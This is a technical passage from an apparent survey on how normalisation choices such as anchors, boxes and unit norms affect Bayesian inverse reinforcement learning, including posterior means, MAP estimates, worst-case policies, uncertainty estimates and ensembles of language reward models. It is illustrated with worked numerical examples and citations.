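The three rewards are in the same class under the old rule, so no amount of data from that period could distinguish between them. Under the new rule, the true reward favours closing and both anchored rewards favour staying. With closing anchored, γ(P' − P)Φ is 0.9 × (−0.2 × 5) = −0.9, so the analyst in effect predicts the behaviour of a firm with a profit of 1.9.

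If the government pays the firm an extra 0.3 per period for staying open under the old transition rule, all three rewards predict the same response, because the payment adds the same known amount to each. Their predictions can differ for a 30% increase in profit, which adds 0.3 to a profit of 1 but only 0.15 to a profit of 0.5. The three rewards also give the same prediction when an action is removed from the menu, as long as the transition rule stays the same. They give the same comparison between two policies under the old transition rule and discount factor, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the logarithms of the expert's choice probabilities are enough to make that comparison.

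The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) also reports that setting a component of profit to zero does no harm when the counterfactual experiment adds a known amount to profits, but can bias the predicted effect enough to reverse its sign when the experiment changes the transition probabilities or the discount factor. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2015) extends the analysis to a framework that, according to the survey, covers almost any such experiment with a single decision-maker.

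When several firms compete, even a known additive change can fail, because a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which is part of its rivals' environment. For the rivals, the subsidy is a change from P to P'.

Gao describes the outside-option normalisation in dynamic discrete choice as "famously *not* free". This is consistent with the theorem that a normalisation cannot change what unlimited data determine, because the firm's old behaviour never determined its response to the new risk. The normalisation picks one of the possible responses.

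Outside information about the anchored reward can narrow those answers. For the firm, this could be the prices similar businesses got for their equipment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using historical outcomes under standard care as the reference in medical problems. In an experiment with 20 actions, combining the demonstrations with a separate sample of states and outcomes recovered the rewards better than anchor-action methods that used only the demonstrations.

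Without such information, a Bayesian analyst can keep the undetermined value in the model and average over it. Suppose the analyst has inferred the anchored profit of 0.5 exactly from the old behaviour and gives the scrap value S a uniform prior from 0 to 10. The true profit is then 0.5 + 0.1S, and closing is the better choice under the new risk whenever S exceeds 2.78. Under this prior, the probability that closing is better is 72%, whereas setting S to zero makes it 0%.

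## Posterior means, most probable rewards and the policies they imply

Acting on inferred rewards requires turning a posterior over many reward functions into a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir recommend planning for the posterior mean reward, and they prove that the resulting policy has the highest expected return under the posterior.

For a fixed policy π, let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows π. The values of the states satisfy V^π = R + γP_πV^π, so

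V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

The matrix depends on the policy but not on the reward. Each row lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state from one starting state. Value is therefore linear in the reward, and averaging over the posterior gives

E[V^π(s, R)] = V^π(s, E[R])

A policy's expected value is thus its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every starting state.

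The proof assumes that the agent commits to one policy. An agent that will learn more about the reward as it acts may do better by adapting. Later papers use the same argument. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates it for expected return, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates it for Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy. Lazzati and Metelli extend it to tasks with a new transition rule or a limit on costs, which works because linearity holds for any set of permitted policies.

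Ramachandran and Amir collect the shortfalls V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R) from all starting states into a vector and claim that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected p-norm of this vector for every p. Their argument works for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the shortfalls, but not in general.

Suppose an agent may start in either of two rooms and makes one choice there, between a and b in room 1 or between c and d in room 2. Under one hypothesis (probability 0.6), the reward for a is 1 higher than for b, and the reward for d is 1 higher than for c. Under the other (probability 0.4), b is better than a by 1 and c is better than d by 2. On average, a is better than b and c is better than d, each by 0.2. But a policy of choosing a and c falls 1 short of the best reward in one of the rooms whichever hypothesis is true, so its expected largest shortfall across the rooms is 1.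 Choosing b and c falls 1 short in both rooms under the first hypothesis and has no shortfall under the second, so its expected largest shortfall is 0.6.

### Additive choices cancel, multiplicative choices do not

Now hold the posterior over equivalence classes fixed and change only the representative of each class. Suppose one analyst represents class u by R_u, and another represents it by R_u + γPΦ_u − Φ_u, with a different potential for each class. Let Φ̄ be the posterior average of the potentials. Because potential shaping is linear in Φ, the second analyst's mean reward is

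E[R_u] + γPΦ̄ − Φ̄

This is the first analyst's mean reward plus a potential-shaping term, so both analysts get the same optimal policies. Shifting the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy either. After eight choices of A in ten, the mean rewards are (1.16, 0) under one normalization and (0.58, −0.58) under the other, and A is optimal under both.

As with the closing firm's anchored rewards, the cancellation holds only if the task never ends and uses the same transition rule and discount factor as the demonstrations.

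Lazzati and Metelli's mean reward for a Boltzmann-rational expert shows the cancellation at work. If the expert's policy is known in every state, their symmetric bounds on V* make the average V* zero. Only the advantages remain, and after rescaling the mean reward is

log[π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)]

The box would generally give a different mean reward for the same expert, but the two would differ only by potential shaping.

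Scale behaves differently. If the analyst multiplies the representative of class u by a positive number k_u, the mean reward becomes

Σ p_u k_u R_u

where p_u is the posterior probability of the class. The scale k_u has the same effect on the policy as a change in the probability. Armstrong (2020), in *Probabilities, weights, sums*, considers an agent told to maximise 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ and asks whether the halves are probabilities that each reward is right or weights for its importance. For choosing a single policy, the answer makes no difference.

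Suppose the data do not identify the scale of the reward, and the posterior contains two hypotheses about the rewards of three options, x, y and z. Hypothesis 1 has probability 0.6 and assigns rewards of 1, 0 and −3 to x, y and z. Hypothesis 2 has probability 0.4 and assigns them rewards of 0, 1 and 0.

| Scaling of each hypothesis | Mean reward of x | Mean reward of y | Mean reward of z | Best option |
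|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest and smallest rewards differ by 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.45 | y, by 0.25 over x |
| L2 norm of 1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | −0.57 | y, by 0.21 over x |
| Rewards of x and y differ by 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −1.80 | x, by 0.20 over y |

Each row uses the same two hypotheses with the same probabilities. In the first row, the very bad option z takes up most of the reward range under hypothesis 1, which shrinks x's advantage over y to 0.25. Option z is not the best under either hypothesis, but removing it would make x the better choice under the same scaling rule.

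Ramachandran and Amir note that multiplying the mean reward by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, multiplying each hypothesis by a separate factor before averaging can change the optimal policy.

If a policy π is optimal under every R_u, it is also optimal under any sum of the R_u with positive weights, so it stays optimal for the mean reward when the hypotheses are rescaled by any positive factors. This is the case when an analyst assumes a perfectly optimal expert and has seen its action in every state. The expert's policy is then optimal under every remaining hypothesis, and therefore for the mean reward in that task. The choice of scale can matter when the remaining hypotheses have no optimal policy in common.

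If β is known, rescaling a hypothesis changes its class. If the analyst infers β along with unit-length weights w, the two natural averages are the mean of w, which treats all hypotheses alike, and the mean of βw, which gives more influence to hypotheses under which the expert is more decisive. Averaging βw is reasonable if the expert's noise has the same size in reward units under every hypothesis, but the analyst cannot test that assumption from demonstrations.

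### The average of unit vectors

The average of different unit vectors has length less than 1. Suppose the prior is uniform on the unit sphere with 64 features, as many as in the Atari experiments of Brown and colleagues, and someone who never makes mistakes says which of two trajectories is better. The answer rules out half of the sphere. By symmetry, the mean of the other half points along the difference between the trajectories' features. With k features, the mean's length is about √(2/(πk)), or 0.10 for k = 64.

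The mean therefore violates the constraint that every sample satisfies. Rescaling it to length 1 does not change the optimal policy, because every weight is multiplied by the same positive factor, but it can badly distort predictions. Suppose a second person with the same weights chooses with β = 1 between two trajectories whose features differ by 3 units in the direction of the first comparison. Averaging the choice probability over the half-sphere gives the better trajectory a 57% chance of being chosen. The original mean also gives 57%, but the rescaled mean gives 95%.

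The mean weight is zero in every direction perpendicular to the comparison. An agent that plans for the mean reward is therefore indifferent to features the data give no information about, even if the true reward probably depends on them strongly.

### States the data never reach

If the expert could have gone to a state and did not, that is some evidence against a high reward there. But if no available action could have led there, and the prior treats rewards as independent, the state's posterior mean reward stays at its prior mean.

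Whether this makes the state look attractive depends on the constraint. Suppose the expert chose A over B eight times in ten, and a third option, C, was never available. With independent standard normal priors on all three rewards, the posterior means are 0.58 for A, −0.58 for B and 0 for C, so A's mean is 0.58 higher than C's. If the analyst instead fixes B's reward at zero and keeps standard normal priors on the other two, A's mean is 0.94 higher than C's. If the analyst fixes A's reward at zero, A and C have the same mean. Each prior makes a different assumption about C relative to A and B, so the results differ by more than a constant added to every reward.

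For a perfectly optimal expert, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms assign a reward of 1 to the action the expert took in a visited state and 0 to the other actions there. In an unvisited state with k actions, they assign 1/k to each action, because under the prior each is equally likely to be the best one. With five actions, each action in an unvisited state thus gets 0.2, more than a known mistake but less than the expert's action.

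For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the most common action in each visited state gets a reward of 0, and every action in an unvisited state gets the logarithm of a small probability that the analyst chooses. If that probability is 0.01, the reward is −4.6, as low as for the rarest actions in visited states. The theory behind this version assumes that the expert visits every state, so the chosen value is needed only for finite samples, which can miss some states. An agent that used this reward would still have a strong incentive to stay in states the expert visited.

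Michini and How restrict the inference to states similar to those the expert visited, as Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). This saves computation, but a planner that may enter the other states still needs rewards for them.

### The case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011) argue in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the posterior mean can imply a policy that contradicts the demonstrations, because it averages over all rewards, including infinitely many under which the expert's actions would be mistakes. They instead recommend the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the reward function with the highest posterior density.

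Their example is a row of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other action always returns it to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the expert always tries to move right. The analyst knows the three middle rewards and infers the other two, which must lie between 0 and 1.

With normal priors centred on the true values, the optimal policy for the posterior mean stays in the first state instead of moving right. With a uniform prior, it also returns to the first state from the second. In both cases, the MAP reward gives the expert's policy.

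The box explains much of this result. If an agent at either end stays put when it cannot move further, the Bellman equations show that always moving right is optimal only when the first state's reward is less than about 0.26 times the last state's. Only 13% of the square of possible rewards satisfies this condition, so the uniform prior puts odds of nearly seven to one against the policy that the expert follows. If another policy is still optimal for the posterior mean after the demonstrations, it is plausible under the model that the expert made mistakes, and by the theorem above the other policy has the higher expected return. An analyst who finds this absurd should change the prior or raise β, since both helped to produce the posterior.

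The example also favors the MAP reward, because the true reward happens to be close to the corner of the box where the MAP reward lies. Raising the last state's reward or lowering the first state's makes every demonstrated action look better, so under the uniform prior the MAP reward is exactly 0 for the first state and 1 for the last, whatever the value of β. If the analyst raised the upper bound to 10, the MAP reward for the last state would be 10. The posterior mean cannot lie on the boundary unless the whole posterior does.

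The MAP reward also depends on how the analyst parameterizes the rewards. In the earlier example, A is chosen eight times in ten and both rewards have uniform priors between −1 and 1. The prior on pairs of rewards is flat, so the posterior density over pairs is highest at every allowed pair with a gap of 1.39. The posterior density over gaps is highest at 0.89, because the flat prior on pairs induces a triangular prior on the gap. The posterior mean of the gap is 0.83 whether the analyst averages the pairs and subtracts or averages the gaps directly.

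A change of coordinates has the same effect even without a box. With a uniform prior on the probability of choosing A, the most probable value of that probability is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. The same posterior, written as a density over gaps, peaks at 1.10. If a known alternative were worth 1.25 more than B, the first estimate would favour A and the second would favour the alternative. Means also change under such non-linear transformations, but expected return is linear in rewards, which is a reason to average rewards rather than probabilities.

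Choi and Kim report that MAP was consistently better than the posterior mean in grid-world experiments, both in the distance from the true weights and in the return lost by the resulting policy. Their results support this when the prior was the Gaussian that generated the true weights. With a uniform prior, the picture is mixed:

| Grid | Weights | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Lost return, mean | Lost return, MAP |
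|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24×24 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32×32 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32×32 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

The posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings, but the MAP estimate lost less return in three of them. MAP's larger weight errors are consistent with many of its weights sitting at the bounds.

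These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the exact posterior mean under a correct model. The demonstrations came from an optimal expert, not a Boltzmann-rational one, and a sampler only approximated the mean. The results still show that MAP can work better in practice. MAP also takes less computation, because Choi and Kim can search for it by gradient ascent instead of solving a planning problem for each of many samples.

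A simulated car race shows how small differences between estimates can change a policy. The expert's weight on high speed was 0.1 times its weight on reaching the goal. The estimated ratio was about 0.33 with the posterior mean and 0.29 with MAP, so both greatly overstated the relative weight on speed. Yet the car took 33 steps on average to reach the goal with the posterior mean's policy and 25 with the MAP policy, compared with the expert's 20.

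A MAP estimate still depends on a prior. Choi and Kim show that several earlier algorithms, not explicitly Bayesian, are equivalent to finding a MAP reward, usually with a uniform or Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown this for one algorithm and a Laplacian prior, but they preferred the posterior mean because posteriors over rewards often have several peaks.

### Planning for the worst case

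An analyst who doesn't trust any prior can avoid averaging altogether. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the data. They choose the policy whose largest possible loss over this set is smallest:

min_π max_R [V*(R) − V^π(R)]

In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of either (1, 0, 0.5) or (0, 1, 0.5). Choosing the first or second action risks a loss of 1, while the third never loses more than 0.5. Neither candidate reward makes the third action best, and no mixture of the two makes it the only best action. A reward function chosen to produce this cautious policy must therefore lie outside the feasible set. A Bayesian who gave the candidates equal probability would be indifferent among the three actions.

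This approach needs no probabilities, but it needs a bound on the rewards. Multiplying a reward by k multiplies every loss by k, so if scale is unidentified and a policy loses anything under some feasible reward, its worst-case loss is infinite. In their work on mean rewards, Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which this happens to every policy, so the criterion cannot be used to choose between them. They note that restricting rewards to a box solves the problem, but it is unclear what bias the box introduces.

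For x, y and z, suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the data determine each hypothesis only up to shift and scale. The worst case always occurs at the largest scale that fits, where the largest and smallest rewards differ by 1. The box constraint therefore biases the policy by selecting the scaling in the first row of the table. The worst-case policy picks y 80% of the time and x 20%, for an expected loss of 0.2 under either hypothesis. Without z, it would pick x and y equally often. Neither policy would change if hypothesis 1 had a probability of 99%, because the criterion ignores probabilities.

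The bound also affects predictions. In a simulated driving task, Lazzati and Metelli use six pieces of feedback to estimate how much an agent prefers one policy to another. The feasible rewards allow any difference in return from −0.62 to 1.02. The worst-case estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. If the feedback only ranks behaviours, allowing rewards up to 2 instead of 1 would double both ends of the interval without any change in the data. The estimate would become 0.4 and the guaranteed maximum error 1.64.

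## Uncertainty estimates for rewards

A posterior gives each reward a mean and a standard deviation. Analysts use the standard deviation to judge how far to trust an estimate, what to ask the expert next and how cautious a policy should be. Some of this spread comes from equivalence classes of reward functions that the demonstrations have not yet ruled out. The rest comes from the variation that the normalization constraint allows within each class.

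With u again standing for the class, the law of total variance separates the two:

Var(R(s) | D) = Var(E[R(s) | u] | D) + E[Var(R(s) | u) | D]

The between-class variance, on the left of the sum, shrinks to zero as the demonstrations narrow the possibilities to one class. The within-class variance, on the right, is an average over the classes that remain plausible. Demonstrations can change which classes enter this average, but not the spread within each class, which comes from the prior p(v | u).

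Amin and Singh make a similar distinction for perfectly optimal experts. They use "representational" for ambiguity about shift and scale, and "experimental" for ambiguity between rewards that one experiment does not distinguish. Observing the agent in more environments can remove only experimental ambiguity.

### Unlimited data under a box

Suppose the rewards of A and B both have uniform priors on [−1, 1], and unlimited choices reveal that the gap d is exactly 1. Then R(B) can lie anywhere from −1 to 0, and R(A) is always 1 higher. The prior is flat, so each reward stays uniform on an interval of length 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29. For a general gap the interval has length 2 − |d|, and the standard deviation is

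(2 − |d|)/√12

When the analyst knows the gap between R(A) and R(B) and has a uniform prior on rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, with Rmax = 1, the posterior standard deviation of R(B) is 0.58 if the expert is indifferent and 0.06 if the gap is 1.8. In both cases the analyst has learned everything that choices can reveal, yet the first standard deviation is about ten times the second. Widening the bounds to Rmax = 10 raises the standard deviation for a gap of 1 from 0.29 to 5.5. If the analyst instead fixes R(B) at zero, the standard deviation is 0.

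With limited data, both kinds of variance contribute. R(A) is d/2 plus the midpoint of the two rewards, so the between-class variance is Var(d)/4 and the within-class variance is the posterior average of (2 − |d|)²/12. For an expert who chooses A 80% of the time:

| Choices observed | Between-class variance of R(A) | Within-class variance of R(A) | Standard deviation of R(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.58 |
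| 10 | 0.065 | 0.127 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.031 | 0.18 |

After ten choices, two thirds of the variance is already between rewards that data cannot distinguish. This within-class variance also falls, but only because a larger gap leaves less room for rewards to vary within the box.

If the expert chooses A and B equally often, the standard deviation of R(A) falls from 0.58 to 0.54 after ten choices, then rises to 0.56 after 1,000 and returns to 0.58 in the limit. As choices accumulate, the posterior concentrates where the gap between R(A) and R(B) is close to zero, and there the box allows R(A) its widest range. An analyst who tracked only this standard deviation would conclude that most of the data had made the reward estimates worse.

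### Error bars under anchors and unit norms

An anchor removes the within-class variance but moves the anchored option's uncertainty onto all the others. Suppose the analyst's errors on ten rewards are independent before fixing a zero point, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth, whose option the expert has rarely faced. Subtracting the tenth reward from the rest gives each of the nine a standard deviation of 1.02 and any two of them a correlation of 0.96, while the tenth appears to have no uncertainty. If the rewards sum to zero instead, the nine have standard deviations of 0.21 and the tenth has 0.90. The difference between any two of the nine has a standard deviation of 0.28 under both conventions, but a reader can't work this out from the anchored version's error bars alone.

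Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, found the same pattern in a real survey. Members of a university department made 750 choices between pairs drawn from 21 online activities. The statistical software took "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data, although it had appeared in only 8 comparisons. All the other activities then had very wide confidence intervals. When the scores had to sum to zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others had narrow ones.

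Wu and colleagues prove that, among linear constraints, the zero-sum constraint gives the smallest total variance. Anchoring one of n scores instead raises the total by n times that score's variance under the zero-sum constraint. (Their printed formula omits the factor n, but the theorem still holds.) In the example with ten rewards, the total rises from 1.2 to 9.4. Their result concerns maximum likelihood estimates, but the algebra is the same for a posterior covariance matrix. The zero-sum constraint is therefore a good default for display, though it adds no information about the expert.

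A unit norm removes uncertainty about magnitude. Let v be the unnormalised weight vector, and suppose its posterior has a small standard deviation τ in every direction. Dividing each sample by its length deletes the error along v and leaves

Var(wᵢ) ≈ (τ²/‖v‖²)(1 − wᵢ²)

If v is centred on (2, 1) with τ = 0.3, the normalised weights are about 0.89 and 0.45, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.12. The weight of the more important feature appears twice as certain, although the errors on the two original weights were equal. This difference comes entirely from the geometry of the sphere, since moving along it near the point where one weight is 1 hardly changes that weight. The normalised estimates also omit the 13% uncertainty about the length of v, and so about how decisive the expert is.

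### Summaries that do not depend on the representative

Gao proves that data can determine a quantity for every possible true reward only if the quantity is constant on equivalence classes. In a one-step choice with known β, the difference between two rewards meets this condition. In a sequential task where rewards depend on actions, the difference can fail to meet it even for two actions in the same state, because potential shaping adds γE[Φ(s')] and the actions may lead to different next states.

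Potential-based shaping does not change the advantage Q*(s,a) − V*(s) or the expert's action probabilities. It also does not change the difference between two policies' values from the same starting state, because it lowers both values by Φ(s). If β is unknown, only the product of β and an advantage is invariant. The expected loss from following one policy instead of another then has no fixed scale, although its sign does not change.

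Summaries of invariant quantities still depend on the prior induced by the constraint. The gap is invariant, but its posterior mean after A was chosen eight times in ten ranged from 0.57 to 1.41 across the four constraints compared earlier. Reporting the gap removes the effect of which reward function represents each equivalence class, but the induced prior still weights the classes unequally.

Calculating an invariant summary from a reward posterior requires the covariances. Bajgar and colleagues model the correlations between Q-values for this reason: a constant shift leaves the likelihood unchanged, so errors in different Q-values tend to move together. For two actions with mean values that differ by Δ, their method approximates the probability of the better one by

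1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ / √(1 + 3β²s²/π²)))

where s² is the variance of the difference between the Q-values. Suppose Δ = 2, β = 1 and each Q-value has a standard deviation of 5. With a correlation of 0.98, s is 1 and the predicted probability is 85%. A method that treated the two errors as independent would set s to 7.1 and predict 62%, mistaking ignorance of the common level for ignorance of the choice.

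### What to ask next

An analyst who can choose the next demonstration or comparison wants the most informative one. A standard measure is the mutual information I(R; D) between the reward and the data, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Since u and v together are just another way of writing R,

I(R; D) = I(u, v; D) = I(u; D) + I(v; D | u)

Once u is fixed, the distribution of D does not depend on v, so I(v; D | u) = 0 and

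I(R; D) = I(u; D)

The argument also holds after some data have been observed, with the current posterior in place of the prior. The expected information gain about the reward therefore equals the expected information gain about the class. Two analysts with the same posterior on classes will rank all possible questions identically, whatever representatives they use. Analysts whose constraints induced different priors may rank the questions differently.

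Rules that select the reward with the largest variance for the next question lack this property. In the example with ten options, an analyst who anchors the tenth reward and follows such a rule will never ask about it, because its variance is zero, even though it is the source of nearly all the uncertainty. With a box, the rule can make the opposite error. Suppose the analyst can ask about either of two unrelated pairs of options. The gap in the first pair is certainly 0, and the gap in the second has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The rewards in the first pair each have a standard deviation of 0.58, and those in the second 0.37, so the rule keeps selecting the first pair, even though its gap is already known.

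Bajgar and colleagues use two rules to choose where the expert's next demonstration should start. One maximises expected information gain about the reward. The other, ActiveVaR, aims to reduce the risk that the learned policy falls far short of the best one. Within a single task, that shortfall is the difference between the two policies' values from the same starting state, so shaping does not affect it.

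### Coverage and the true reward

A 90% credible interval is well calibrated if it contains the true value in 90% of cases. For a reward, the true value depends on the normalization convention. If a simulated expert has rewards of 11 and 10, no interval inside [−1, 1] can contain either, even when the analyst has estimated the difference between them exactly. The analyst must first put the true rewards into the same convention as the estimate, for example by subtracting R(B) = 10 from both to get (1, 0). Amin and Singh similarly define approximate identification by putting both the estimated and the true rewards in their 0-to-1 form and taking the largest remaining difference.

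A box does not select a single representative from each class, so conversion is impossible and coverage depends on where in its class the true reward lies. With unlimited data and a gap of 1, the central 90% interval for R(A) runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The interval always contains the true value if the expert's rewards are (0.5, −0.5) and never does if they are (0.98, −0.02), although the two experts behave identically. If a simulation draws the true rewards from the box prior, the intervals will cover 90% of them on average, but for the position within a class, this checks only that the simulation and the analyst used the same prior.

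Anchoring a reward inflates the average coverage across states, because the anchored reward's interval has zero width and always contains the true reward once that is converted to the same normalization. Coverage of action probabilities needs no conversion, and Bajgar and colleagues report it separately from coverage of rewards.

### Putting samples in one convention before measuring spread

An analyst with samples from a box posterior can remove the within-class variance by replacing each sample with a fixed representative of its class. With a gap of 1, the samples (0.9, −0.1), (0.6, −0.4) and (0.3, −0.7) all become (0.5, −0.5) after subtracting each sample's own mean. Subtracting the same constant from every sample would leave the variance unchanged.

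When rewards depend on actions, the analyst can use each sample's own V* as the potential. This turns the sampled reward into its advantages:

R(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Most samplers calculate these values anyway to evaluate the likelihood.

Normalising scale requires more care. If β is known, dividing each sample by its range discards information in the data. Even when β is unknown, converting samples to a range from 0 to 1 gives misleading uncertainty estimates when the reward is nearly constant. Suppose an expert has chosen A and B 500 times each, so that the gap between their rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A sample of (0.01, 0) becomes (1, 0), and a sample of (0, 0.01) becomes (0, 1). Each converted reward is therefore 0 in half the samples and 1 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible on that scale. This is a small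 instance of a problem that Gao describes from earlier work by Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha, which shows that poor normalisations can produce posteriors with several peaks and misleading statements of uncertainty. Multiplying each sample by its own β avoids the problem, because the gap then stays near zero when the expert is nearly indifferent.

### Ensembles of language reward models

The largest current use of reward uncertainty is in training language models. A reward model assigns a score r(x,y) to a response y to a prompt x, and developers train it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two scores exactly as in the A-or-B problem. Adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the choices can't determine the constant for each prompt.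 To estimate uncertainty, developers often train an ensemble of several reward models and measure how much their scores for a response differ.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if the models settle on different constants, the median or minimum score across the ensemble is "meaningless". For example, if one model's scores for a prompt all sit far below the others', the minimum is always that model's score and the rest of the ensemble has no influence. Their remedy is to penalise the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair,

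(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where y⁺ is the preferred response. This pulls each pair towards a zero sum without penalising the gap. (As printed, the penalty is added to an objective that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero, but the text makes the intention clear.) The convention is only as good as the pair that defines it. A third response to the same prompt gets a score relative to the midpoint of the training pair, and a new prompt gets whatever constant the network extrapolates.

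*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same penalty for its ensembles. It calls centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, because stray constants can cause large, unintended standard deviations. These could greatly widen its confidence bounds. The upper bound on the probability that y beats y' combines the highest plausible score for y with the lowest for y', and the lower bound does the reverse. Suppose every model in an ensemble scores y exactly 1 higher than y', which implies a probability of 73%, but the models' constants have a standard deviation of 2. If the bounds on each score are one standard deviation from the mean, the bounds on the probability are 5% and 99%. The calibration measure for bounds in *RewardUQ* would not detect this problem, because it penalises only bounds that are too narrow, but the paper's ranking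 score would, because it rewards confident correct predictions.

*RewardUQ* also tests a Bayesian method that puts a Gaussian prior on the final layer's weights, with variance 1/λ in every direction. Data enter the posterior precision matrix H only through differences between the features of the two responses in a pair:

H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The loss for this method has a penalty on the weights but no centring term, so a combination of features that always has the same value for both responses, such as one that encodes the prompt's topic, keeps its prior variance of 1/λ however many comparisons people make. The reported uncertainty of a single score, √(zᵀH⁻¹z), includes this variance. Replacing z with z − z' would give the uncertainty of the difference between two responses' scores, in which the shared features cancel.

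Stray constants can also hide real disagreement between models. Eisenstein and colleagues test a rule that combines scores by subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. Suppose the models' errors on two responses have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, so the rule should penalise the less certain response by 0.8 more. If the constants vary independently of these errors with a standard deviation of 3, the total standard deviations become 3.01 and 3.16, and the extra penalty falls to about 0.16.

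Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one answer to a question about who created Superman. This spread does not by itself show that the models disagree about people's preferences, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts. Banerjee et al. use the variance of the scores, σ², to limit how far the language model may move towards uncertain responses, so any variance in these constants would restrict the model unnecessarily.

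The zero point also affects their theory. They give the best policy as proportional to π₀ exp(r/(βσ²)), where π₀ is the original policy and β here sets the strength of the limit. Suppose π₀ gives two responses equal probability, both score 1, their variances are 1 and 2, and β = 1. Under this formula, the more certain response has a probability of 62%. Subtracting 2 from both scores reduces this to 38%, making the less certain response more likely. Solving their optimisation problem directly gives r − μ(x) in place of r, where μ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any constant added to both scores then cancels, so the more certain response has a probability of 65% whatever the zero point.

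Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a version of the variance split for a panel of J judges. They write each score as the response's true quality, plus a judge's offset for the prompt, plus an error that varies with the response. The expected disagreement is then

(1/J)‖Pb(x)‖² + (1/J) tr(PΣₓ)

where b(x) lists the offsets, Σₓ is the covariance of the errors and P subtracts the panel's average. With two judges whose offsets are 1 and −1 and whose errors are independent with variance 0.25, the offsets account for 89% of the disagreement. Calibrating each judge once across all prompts does not remove them, because they differ from prompt to prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt does. Even then, as Afrin and Shihab prove, disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

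Offsets don't change which response to a prompt scores best under a single model or the ensemble's mean. *Poolwise* (2026) centred scores for 378 prompts in eighteen ways, and the order within a prompt never changed. Offsets do matter for methods that favour or penalise reward models according to the total reward a policy could earn, since adding a constant raises that total. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore subtracts the value of a fixed reference policy, which cancels any per-prompt constant.

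*DARC* (2026) goes further and standardises each model's scores within a prompt, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes sense for models whose scores have no common units, but it has the same effect as a unit norm. Suppose one model scores the first of two responses 0.1 higher, which implies a 52% probability that it is better, and another scores the second 3 higher, which implies 95%. With one score per response, both gaps become 1.41 after standardising, so the two models cancel when averaged. Averaging the original gaps would favour the second response by 1.45.

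Another option is to measure uncertainty on an invariant quantity from the start. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes confidence intervals for differences between rewards and for rankings. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a model to output a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for probabilities, over the chance that one response beats another. Its mean depends only on the difference between two utility scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. The width still depends on the analyst's choices. Hong and colleagues show that if the model could fit each training comparison freely, the best mean under a uniform prior would be (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), where λ is the weight on staying close to the prior. The same single choice would then give a mean of 67%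 for λ = 1 and 92% for λ = 0.1.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also used an invariant quantity, the variation in an ensemble's predicted probabilities. From each random set of 16 comparisons between summaries, they requested the label for the one with the most variation. After 4,096 labels, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. In a separate test with known probabilities, the rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error was at most 0.36. Arbitrary constants added to the rewards cannot explain either result, because they cancel in the probabilities. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too alike, since all started from the same pretrained network.

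## Do the constraints help samplers mix?

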